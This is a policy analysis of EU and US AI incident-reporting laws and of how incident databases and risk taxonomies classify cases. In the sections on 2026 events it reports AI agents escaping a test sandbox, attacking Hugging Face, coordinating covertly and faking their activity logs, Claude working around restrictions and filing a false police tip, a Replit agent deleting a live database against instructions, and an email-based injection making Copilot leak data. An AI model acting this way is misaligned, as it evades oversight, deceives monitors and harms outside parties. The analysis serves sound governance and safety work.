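The kind of harm seems to have mattered more. One fake nude image is enough to show what is wrong with the system that made it, and hardly anyone defends such systems. Roeingh points out that no single message from an AI companion may look harmful, even if months of conversation leave a child dependent on it. Some users also find comfort in companions. A ban would therefore be too blunt for most of these products, and legislators would have to decide which features to restrict. General-purpose models were not obviously harmful either, but they had become too prominent to leave out of a law about AI.

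The existence of other laws is a weaker explanation. The legislators acknowledged that making intimate images of people without consent may already be a crime, and they added the ban anyway. If other laws cover only part of a problem, that is a reason to check what they miss.

The Commission may also face a legal obstacle that it did not discuss. An app that offers friendship does not clearly fit any of the eight areas unless it recognises emotions, which would bring it under biometrics. A therapy chatbot might count as an essential service on a broad reading. If neither fits, the Commission cannot list them by delegated act even with more evidence of harm, and covering companions will require a new area or a separate law.

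### Is waiting for evidence reasonable?

The Commission gives two main reasons for leaving Annex III unchanged. First, nobody has yet applied the high-risk rules, so it is too early to judge where they fall short. Second, there is little evidence that the unlisted systems are as dangerous as the listed ones. Member states made much the same argument.

The first reason is fairly strong for borderline cases. Guidelines may establish that an existing entry covers tenant screening, and a new entry would then only cause confusion. Waiting also does less harm than it seems, because even an entry added in May 2026 would have created no high-risk duties until December 2027. The delay becomes harmful if the Commission is still waiting by then, since listed systems will have to meet requirements that don't apply to equally risky unlisted ones.

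That reason is weaker for companions. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of listed systems will have to keep logs and report serious incidents. Most companion providers will have neither duty under the Act, so it will produce much better evidence about CV-screening software than about companions. The European Commission has asked national authorities to pay particular attention to systems that are in an Annex III area but not on the list. That may help with tenant screening and debt collection, but it could miss products outside every area. It also depends on member states having authorities in place. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that only eight member states' contact points had been listed by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for designating authorities.

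There was more evidence on companions than the review suggests. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, writes that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe. In the United States, a mother sued the companion service Character.AI in October 2024 over her teenage son's suicide. Newspapers covered the case widely, and it falls within the period of the Commission's data, but the review's incident section does not discuss companions. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million data protection fine against the companion app Replika. A settlement does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, and a handful of cases cannot establish how common the harm is. But these cases seem to be the kind of documented concern that Article 7 allows the Commission to consider.

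Comparing AI companions with listed systems is difficult because providers of neither yet have to report incidents under the high-risk rules. Before those rules apply, the Commission could still order studies, ask providers for usage data, or examine complaints and court files.

The second annual assessment is due in 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the Act, briefed an advisory forum on 16 November about enforcement, the KIDS Act and recent AI incidents, but it does not mention a second assessment. If the second assessment is as late as the first, it will appear in about May 2027. The Commission could then still add tenant screening by delegated act before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, even if Parliament or the Council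 took the full six months to consider the addition.

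## Which AI events must be reported by law, and which fall outside the definitions

The incident data in the European Commission's review of its high-risk list came mostly from news stories. Incident-reporting laws are supposed to produce better evidence. Each law has a reporting trigger, which is the legal definition of the events a developer must report to an authority. These triggers are also closed lists, so a developer may keep an event private if it isn't on the list, even if others could learn a lot from it.

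As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

### The definitions side by side

The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines this as an event or malfunction in which an AI system causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

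- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 regulates developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models and requires reports of a "critical safety incident". The definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, has four limbs:

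1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

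A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

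New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, but the amended version adopts California's, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Illinois uses the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
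|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models |
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Yes, under the Act's definition | Yes for limbs 1 to 3, no for limb 4 | As in California |
| Near misses | Not covered | Not covered by the definition | Only deception under limb 4 | As in California |
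| Tests | Only tests in real-world conditions | Not excluded, but unreleased models may be | Covered, except that limb 4 exempts tests designed to elicit the deception | As in California |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, but see below | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

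Article 73 has little practical effect so far because it binds hardly any providers until the high-risk requirements apply. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) points out that the article has applied since August 2026, whereas the amended Act postpones those requirements to December 2027 at the earliest.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 with fines since 2 August 2026. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets fixed deadlines for the article's requirement to report "without undue delay": two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the Act's other harms. It also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49).

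### Two events from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack, with some safety filters switched off. AI agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and that Hugging Face detected and stopped it by itself.

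METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

In the second, less dramatic event, Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic disclosed the actions in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* and described their impact as minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam.

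| Condition | Break-in at Hugging Face | Claude's actions on websites |
|---|---|---|
| EU (a), death or serious harm to health | Fails: nobody was hurt | Fails |
| EU (b), "serious and irreversible" disruption | Fails: Hugging Face stopped the attack | Fails: the tip was treated as spam |
| EU (c), fundamental rights | Possible if the agents exposed personal data | Fails on the known facts |
| EU (d), "serious harm" to property | Doubtful: known losses are limited | Fails |
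| California 1, model weights | Fails: no known theft of weights, no injury | Fails |
| California 2, catastrophic risk | Fails on the amount of harm, although the conduct matches | Fails |
| California 3, loss of control | Fails on "death or bodily injury" | Fails on the same words |
| California 4, deception | Disputed | Fails: the false tip was not "against the frontier developer" |

The break-in matches two of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded OpenAI's control. But it doesn't meet limb 2, because the damage was far below $1 billion. Limb 3 also covers this kind of event, and the break-in falls outside it only because nobody was injured.

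This was deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". The authorities would probably hear about an incident that had injured people even without a reporting duty. The duty would add more when a company had lost control of a model and nobody outside knew.

### Whether the agents' deception was reportable

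Limb 4 is the only part of California's definition that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the break-in met it in July, before METR published anything. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also doubted that the exception for evaluations applied, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to meet, because the break-in caused no injuries and little financial loss.

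METR's findings strengthen the case for reporting, because agents that fake their own logs seem to be deceiving the people who monitor them. Whether the last condition is met is still open to argument. It concerns what the model's conduct demonstrates about future risk, so the small loss is not decisive, and hundreds of agents joining an unsupervised attack is some evidence of greater danger. But a developer that preferred not to report could reasonably argue that a break-in at one company falls far short of 50 deaths.

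California's emergency office took the developer-friendly view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, its deputy director for homeland security, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before METR published its investigation, so he may not have known about the faked logs. KQED goes further, writing that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Neither statement accounts for limb 4, which requires no harm and exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

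### The same break-in under EU law

In the EU, the first half of the definition is easy to meet. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 counts even "unexpected behaviors" as an incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. It is harder to show that the event led to one of the four harms. A leak of personal data might have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, but when KQED wrote its article it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. Under the draft, interference with those rights would also have to be reported only if it was large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

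The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, fits the break-in better than the Act does because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

Companies test models before releasing them, and the Act may not cover a model used only inside the company, because it defines a provider as someone who places a system or model on the EU market. The agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames. A developer's most capable and least restricted models are often unreleased, so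 excluding them could matter more than the wording of the four harms.

### Why the false tip is not covered

The false police tip is further from every definition. Limb 4 of California's law concerns deception of the developer, but the tip could have deceived a police force. Claude's tendency to work around restrictions comes closer to subverting Anthropic's controls, but a model can ignore a restriction without deceiving anyone. It would also be hard to argue that the tip demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties.

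SB 53 may not require a report about Haiku 4.5. Developers must report incidents involving their frontier models, but the law only encourages reports about other models. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its training may have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold for a frontier model. A less capable model can still waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

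The false tip did no known damage, and a report about it may be of little use to a state emergency office. It would have been more useful to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). None of the four laws in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation affected by its model.

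### What the authorities were told

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI publicly said on 21 July that its models were. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. California interpreted the law as not entitling it to a report.

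In another OpenAI incident, agents took over a dormant German wiki in May and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the incident became public only in September. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as "RubyGems", when Euractiv asked the Commission about it. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, says that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

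Anthropic's summer incidents, which were separate from those in its October publication, included a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and asked both companies for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. No statutory report about the actions in the October publication is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because California exempts such reports from its public records law.

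Voluntary disclosure let OpenAI decide what others could examine. Mission Local reports that outside investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

California eventually sought the missing information through an investigation, in which its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about safety (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The court has yet to decide these claims. A subpoena can produce far more evidence than an incident form, but prosecutors can't investigate an event they don't know about.

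### What a report about an agent would need to contain

Even when an event qualifies, the authorities may learn little about it. California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the developer was using the model internally. Because the second item requires reasons the event qualifies, the form has no place for an event that seems important but doesn't meet any part of the definition.

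For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova and Grosse collected the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on what an incident report should contain when an agent is involved. They focus mainly on agents that attackers have compromised, but suggest that the same description could be used for agents that cause incidents themselves, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

The experts' central point is that an agent's failure usually develops over many steps. A chatbot's harmful answer can often be understood from one question and one reply. To reconstruct what an agent did, an investigator needs several kinds of record:

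- the messages, instructions and outside data that the agent received, in order;
- what it read from and wrote to its memory;
- the tools it could use, and those it did use;
- how much autonomy its designers intended, and how much it had in practice;
- on whose behalf it acted, and what it exchanged with other agents.

The last item matters because each agent in a group may work as expected while their interaction causes a failure. The Act requires logs for high-risk systems and sets a minimum retention period of six months, but it does not specify fields for memory, tools or delegation. If someone tampers with an agent's memory gradually, the earliest logs may be gone before anyone notices.

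Detailed records can contain personal data and trade secrets, and an attacker might provoke an incident to make the victim disclose confidential information. The experts also warn that a compromised agent could alter its logs, so they want tamper-resistant records. METR's finding about faked logs suggests that uncompromised agents should have them too. The study collected expert opinion and did not test which records help investigators most, so its list is better read as a starting point than as a minimum standard.

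Pustozerova and colleagues also note that Article 73 requires providers to report harm, but not compromises that cause no harm. If someone takes over an agent and its owner notices in time to prevent harm, the provider does not have to report the takeover under that article.

### Floods of reports and near misses

Narrow triggers have a practical justification. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. Agents make small mistakes constantly, and if developers had to report each one, officials could miss the serious cases. The EU unit that enforces the rules for advanced models had 36 people in August 2026, according to The Next Web. The laws also don't specify how to count incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of incident reporting. The break-in involved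 700 agents, and a badly drafted rule could require a separate report for each.

Aviation collects many reports of events in which nobody was hurt. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and other staff. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person responsible reports it within ten days. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 gives aviation staff 72 hours to report occurrences on an official list, including many that could have endangered an aircraft but did not. It also requires organisations to run a voluntary channel for occurrences the list may miss. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that a law can require reporting and also protect the people who report.

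Aviation is an imperfect comparison because a pilot who reports a mistake gives up little, whereas an AI company may hand evidence to an attorney general who later sues it. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but that assurance does not stop anyone from using the reported facts. Aviation authorities have also had decades to learn which near misses matter. Voluntary AI databases accept some near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring them.

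A duty to report near misses could have given California a warning before the break-in. OpenAI reported that in late May it saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue, as Constantin writes. If California had required a report of that escape within 15 days, its emergency office would have received one by mid-June, weeks before the attack in July. The office might not have acted on it, since SB 53 lets it review reports but not stop a test.

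Arnold and Llerena propose a compromise in which developers would file short reports on a wider range of events, such as unexpected behaviour and safety failures, and give full details only for the worst events or when officials ask. Most could file periodically instead of within days. That would keep developers' costs low, though someone would still have to read the reports. Even a hundred short reports a month would be few compared with the number filed in aviation.

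OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The governor's office says that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three of its definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies have to report, and the review does not have to consider which events they report. The definition of a critical safety incident will therefore stay as it is unless the legislature takes it up separately.

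## How incident databases and risk catalogues code cases that fit no category

Many events that developers need not report to an authority still become public through journalists, researchers, victims or the developers themselves. Several organisations collect these events in databases and label them so that others can count and compare them. No legal duty depends on the labels, so the people who assign them, unlike providers under the AI Act, have no financial reason to prefer one category to another. However, the way they label events can still make unfamiliar cases hard to tell apart from familiar ones.

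### From a news story to a coded record

The AI Incident Database has been public since November 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how editors turn a source into a record.

1. Someone submits a source, often a news article, and an editor enters it as a "report".
2. The editor decides whether the report describes an incident. It needs a specific event with actual harm or a credible near harm. The harm must also pass a "but-for" test: without the AI system, it probably would not have happened in much the same way.
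3. If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the report to the existing record. Otherwise the editor creates a new record, writes a short description, and tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.
4. People or language models may add labels from separate taxonomies, sometimes long afterwards.

A report that fails the second step can still enter the database as an "issue", meaning a hazard or concern without a qualifying event. Editors who cannot tell whether an event is new should keep the report and ask for a review. Both rules are sensible because they help editors avoid forcing reports into categories that don't fit. The guide also discourages routine "Unknown" tags. This keeps records tidy but makes a blank field ambiguous, since the editor may have found nothing or may not have looked.

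The rule on near harm affects agents in particular. A robot moving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but a robot detecting the problem and shutting itself down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. By the same reasoning, an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment would normally not be recorded as an incident.

The OECD's monitor, from which the European Commission took its incidents, selects events entirely by software and listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards by November 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it retrieves AI-related news events from the Event Registry service. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. "Unrelated"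 is the residual class, and an event that GPT-4o mini wrongly filters out never gets coded. The models also classify events from a summary, which may leave out the detail that made the case unusual.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human curators. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of more than 2,200 incidents from the media, labelled by sector, technology, purpose and impact. A separate harm taxonomy built on it has nine categories and 69 subcategories. AIAAIC also accepts events that could have caused harm but did not, so its records and the OECD's incidents cover different sets of events even before labels are applied.

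### Label sets that cover part of a database

The share of cases in residual categories is easiest to find for the AI Incident Database, which displays its label counts. The database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. Its record numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

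Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what a system was for, which technology it used and why it failed. Software assigned the labels in the third set, which comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

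| Label set | Incidents labelled | Residual or doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, first version | 99 for severity of harm | "Unclear/unknown": 16 (16%) |
| CSET, second version | Nearly 300 | Sector "other", "other service activities" or "unclear": 5 of 268 labels (1.9%) |
| GMF | A small part (the commonest technology label has 74) | "Potential" marks a probable but unconfirmed label |
| MIT, causes | 988 | "Other": 8 for who caused it, 8 for timing, 12 for intent (0.8% to 1.2%) |
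| MIT, domains | 988 | No residual label |

The severity figures come from the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page and the sector figures from its *CSETv1 Charts*. A news story nearly always makes clear which industry an incident happened in, but often not how badly people were hurt, so one field can have almost no residual cases while another has many.

GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page. They can therefore record that an incident probably involved a transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) instead of coding it as "unclear".

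The low residual figures for the MIT causes on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page cover only the 988 incidents that have labels. Record numbers run up to 1618, so some 600 incidents apparently have no MIT label, although the exact number depends on how many records editors have merged or retired. If unlabelled incidents also count as residual, the share rises from about 1% to almost 40%. An analyst who downloads only the labelled records would not notice this.

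CSET's annotators stopped labeling cases in June 2024, before agents were common products, so the low share of cases they put in residual categories doesn't show how well CSET's categories would fit cases involving agents.

### Two experts and eight models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a separate project that uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's reports with five taxonomies, covering severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, domain and subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliable such labels are. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. The update compared eight models' classifications with that consensus.

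The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk levels. Across all the models and instructions tested, 57% of the errors were underestimates of the risk and 43% were overestimates, which the team did not consider a strong bias.

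A clearer explanation of the risk levels improved Claude Opus 4.6's results, which then matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five taxonomies. However, the team refined the instructions on the same ten incidents it used to measure the results, so performance on new incidents may be lower. With so few incidents, changing one label also moves exact agreement by ten percentage points. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

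The test could not show whether models can identify a case that fits no category, because every incident in the sample already had a domain and the models had to choose a single category in each taxonomy. The sample contained one incident from each of the seven domains and three more from the most common ones. The team suggests that in future work, models could instead score each domain's relevance to an incident. Low scores in all seven domains would then flag an incident that models currently have to force into a category.

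A model may also label the same incident differently from one run to the next. Across three runs on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, while the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time. If a database relabelled its records with a model like Haiku, some incidents would move to a different category even though nothing about them had changed.

### Why "other" is larger in a catalogue of risks

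The MIT labels above come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks described in existing taxonomies, reports and papers. The same three questions about cause therefore apply to both risks and incidents, but the answers for risks are very different from those for incidents.

| | Risks, 2024 | Risks, April 2025 | Incidents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 51% | 41% | 71% |
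| Caused by humans | 34% | 39% | 28% |
| Cause "other" | 15%, including any uncoded | 20% | 0.8% |
| Timing "other" | 25%, including any uncoded | 25% | 0.8% |
| Intent "other" | – | 31% | 1.2% |

The 2024 figures are what remains after subtracting the percentages in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* from 100%. The April 2025 figures come from an updated version of Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), which covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 more in December without a new breakdown. The total is now 1,725 risks from 74 sources, according to the 2026 version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI risk repository*.

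Most of the difference between risks and incidents probably comes from the source material. Slattery and colleagues code each risk as its original author presented it, without interpretation, and general warnings often leave out who or what causes the harm and when. News reports of incidents usually include both. One of the Repository's examples of "other" is a sentence about the electricity and cooling water that generative models need. Developers use these resources both before and after release, so neither timing label fits.

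"Other" includes risks caused by neither humans nor AI, risks with ambiguous descriptions, and risks that fit both the human and AI categories. Only the first kind would need a new category. The residual shares here, 20% and 31%, are high mostly because the source texts are vague or very general.

It is also unclear why the share of risks with no clear cause rose from 15% to 20%. The later documents may describe risks in more general terms. Coding practice may have contributed too, because the MIT AI Risk Repository (2025) reports that a single author has extracted and coded the risks in each update from the second version onwards. Without a second coder, nobody can tell whether the rise reflects a change in the literature or in one person's coding habits.

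The MIT AI Risk Repository's seven domains have no "other" label. When a risk did not fit their initial taxonomy, the researchers changed a category or created one. In 2025 they added a 24th subdomain, "multi-agent risks", which covers risks such as collusion between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. It holds 3% of the risks, drawn from only 5% of the documents. The AI Incident Database's list of MIT subdomains still includes only the first 23, so its users cannot select multi-agent incidents, even though the list has the same name as the MIT taxonomy.

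### When technology overtakes the labels

A label set can become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues write that a taxonomy based on AI methods and designed before the transformer era would now classify most incidents as "other". This is an example from a list of open problems, not a measurement, but it is plausible. A list from 2015 might have had entries for decision trees and image recognition, and nearly every chatbot incident since 2022 would have fit none of its entries.

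GMF already has a transformer label, but its most frequent confirmed technologies are object detection, image segmentation and convolutional networks, all mainly used in computer vision. The transformer label is among the five most common only as a "potential" technology, with 33 incidents. Annotators have apparently labelled too few recent incidents for transformers to dominate.

Revising the list of categories can make room for cases that fit none of them, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that if the list keeps changing, counts from different years are no longer comparable. Suppose a database adds the category "AI agent" in 2026. Its chart will show no agent incidents in 2025 and perhaps a hundred in 2026, although many earlier agent incidents may be recorded under "chatbot" or "other". Recoding the old records would solve this, but someone would have to read them all again. Leaving the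 list alone keeps the series consistent, but "other" grows until the chart is no longer very informative.

The AI Incident Database's October 2026 guide adds standard tags for AI agent systems and coding assistants, but does not require editors to research older records to add them. That is reasonable for a project with limited staff, but any rise in the count of agent tags over the next few years will partly reflect the introduction of these tags.

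Counts can be inconsistent even when the categories stay the same. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database showed 270 incidents in the MIT domain for system safety and failures. In July 2026 it showed 261, while the count for malicious use rose from 157 to 283. A cumulative count can fall only if somebody removes records or changes their labels, so analysts studying trends need to keep dated copies of the data.

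A taxonomy based on harm goes out of date more slowly than one based on technology, since "financial loss" means much the same now as it did before transformers. But harm categories don't identify the technology involved, so they cannot show whether an AI agent caused the loss.

### What happens to an agent incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a completed record can leave out. A coder applying the MIT labels could easily record AI as the cause. The timing is harder to code, because deployment means use by end users rather than only by developers. OpenAI was running an internal test, which suggests "pre-deployment", but one of the models was already on the market and the victim was an outside company. The intent depends on whether the coder considers the agents' goal or OpenAI's. Possible subdomains include "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals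 or values" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

The coder could fill in every field without choosing "other", and the labels would still not record that hundreds of agents acted together, which tools they used or how they reached the internet.

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, found evidence of the same problem when they asked 26 workers to classify risks from workplace agents. Each worker sorted five cases using three taxonomies and could answer "no good fit". With the MIT domains, the workers found a category 96.9% of the time, or in all but about four of 130 attempts. But 52% of their answers fell in the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which holds about 26% of both the risks in MIT's catalogue and the labelled incidents.

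La Malfa and colleagues argue that this domain is a catch-all that did not match the risks well. Their criticism is partly fair. An agent misreading an instruction is a system failure, so the label is correct, but it does not distinguish the case from many others. The MIT taxonomy also has subdomains that could divide the group, although the tested version had 23, so it apparently lacked the one for multi-agent risks. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether an incident taxonomy can cover everything without becoming too coarse to be informative, and this result suggests what that coarseness would look like in practice.

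### Building categories from imagined cases

La Malfa and colleagues wanted to categorize the risks of agents at work. They generated most of their cases because they found that incident databases miss slow harms, such as the loss of a professional skill. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked the language model GPT-4o mini to list up to five things that could go wrong if an agent did each task or helped with it. This produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave.

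The researchers then tried to place all 8,589 cases in the taxonomy of generative AI risks from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues. GPT-4o mini sorted the generated scenarios, and people sorted the real cases. Cases with no suitable match were labeled "unmatched". The team looked for recurring themes among these cases and made each theme a new subcategory, or a new category if it fit under no existing one.

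The result has 15 categories and 44 subcategories, compared with 12 and 48 in the original, so the team must also have merged or dropped some subcategories. La Malfa and colleagues do not give the number of unmatched cases in the paper, though it would have been the most direct measure of how poorly a taxonomy for generative AI fits agents.

The largest category is erroneous actions, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios, followed by "capability erosion", the loss of workers' skills and oversight, with 21.3%. The researchers acknowledge that these percentages describe the output of one language model, not how often such problems occur. Only 2.7% of the cases were real. The same small model wrote the scenarios, labelled their severity and sorted them into the original taxonomy, so its blind spots could affect every stage.

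Workers found the scenarios plausible, rating them 4.03 out of 5 on average. The study's 450 evaluations cover only about 100 different scenarios, because workers in the same job rated the same ten. A second language model rated the whole set and gave it a higher score, 4.81.

One category, geopolitical and security risks, appeared only among the 233 real incidents. The researchers assigned none of the 8,356 generated scenarios to it, possibly because the prompt focused on individual job tasks. Skill loss may show the opposite pattern, appearing in generated scenarios but not in incident reports, because journalists cannot report it as a single event. A taxonomy for agents therefore seems to need both real incidents and generated scenarios.

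### A registry with compulsory fields

In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a change freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Both could count as agent incidents, although the researchers documented no harm to a customer in the Copilot case.

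Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue that keeps such events apart. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a source, a supporting quotation and a permanent number, along with fields that general databases do not consistently require:

- what the agent did, as opposed to what people did with its output;
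- how autonomously it worked and which tools it could use;
- what started the event, such as a malicious email or an ordinary request;
- whether a safeguard existed and whether the agent got past it;
- whether anyone suffered real harm.

The record includes an explicit note when the source does not establish a fact. Kumar and colleagues compared their fields with those of the other databases and found that the AI Incident Database captures such details only partly, through optional taxonomies. The OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker do not explicitly require them.

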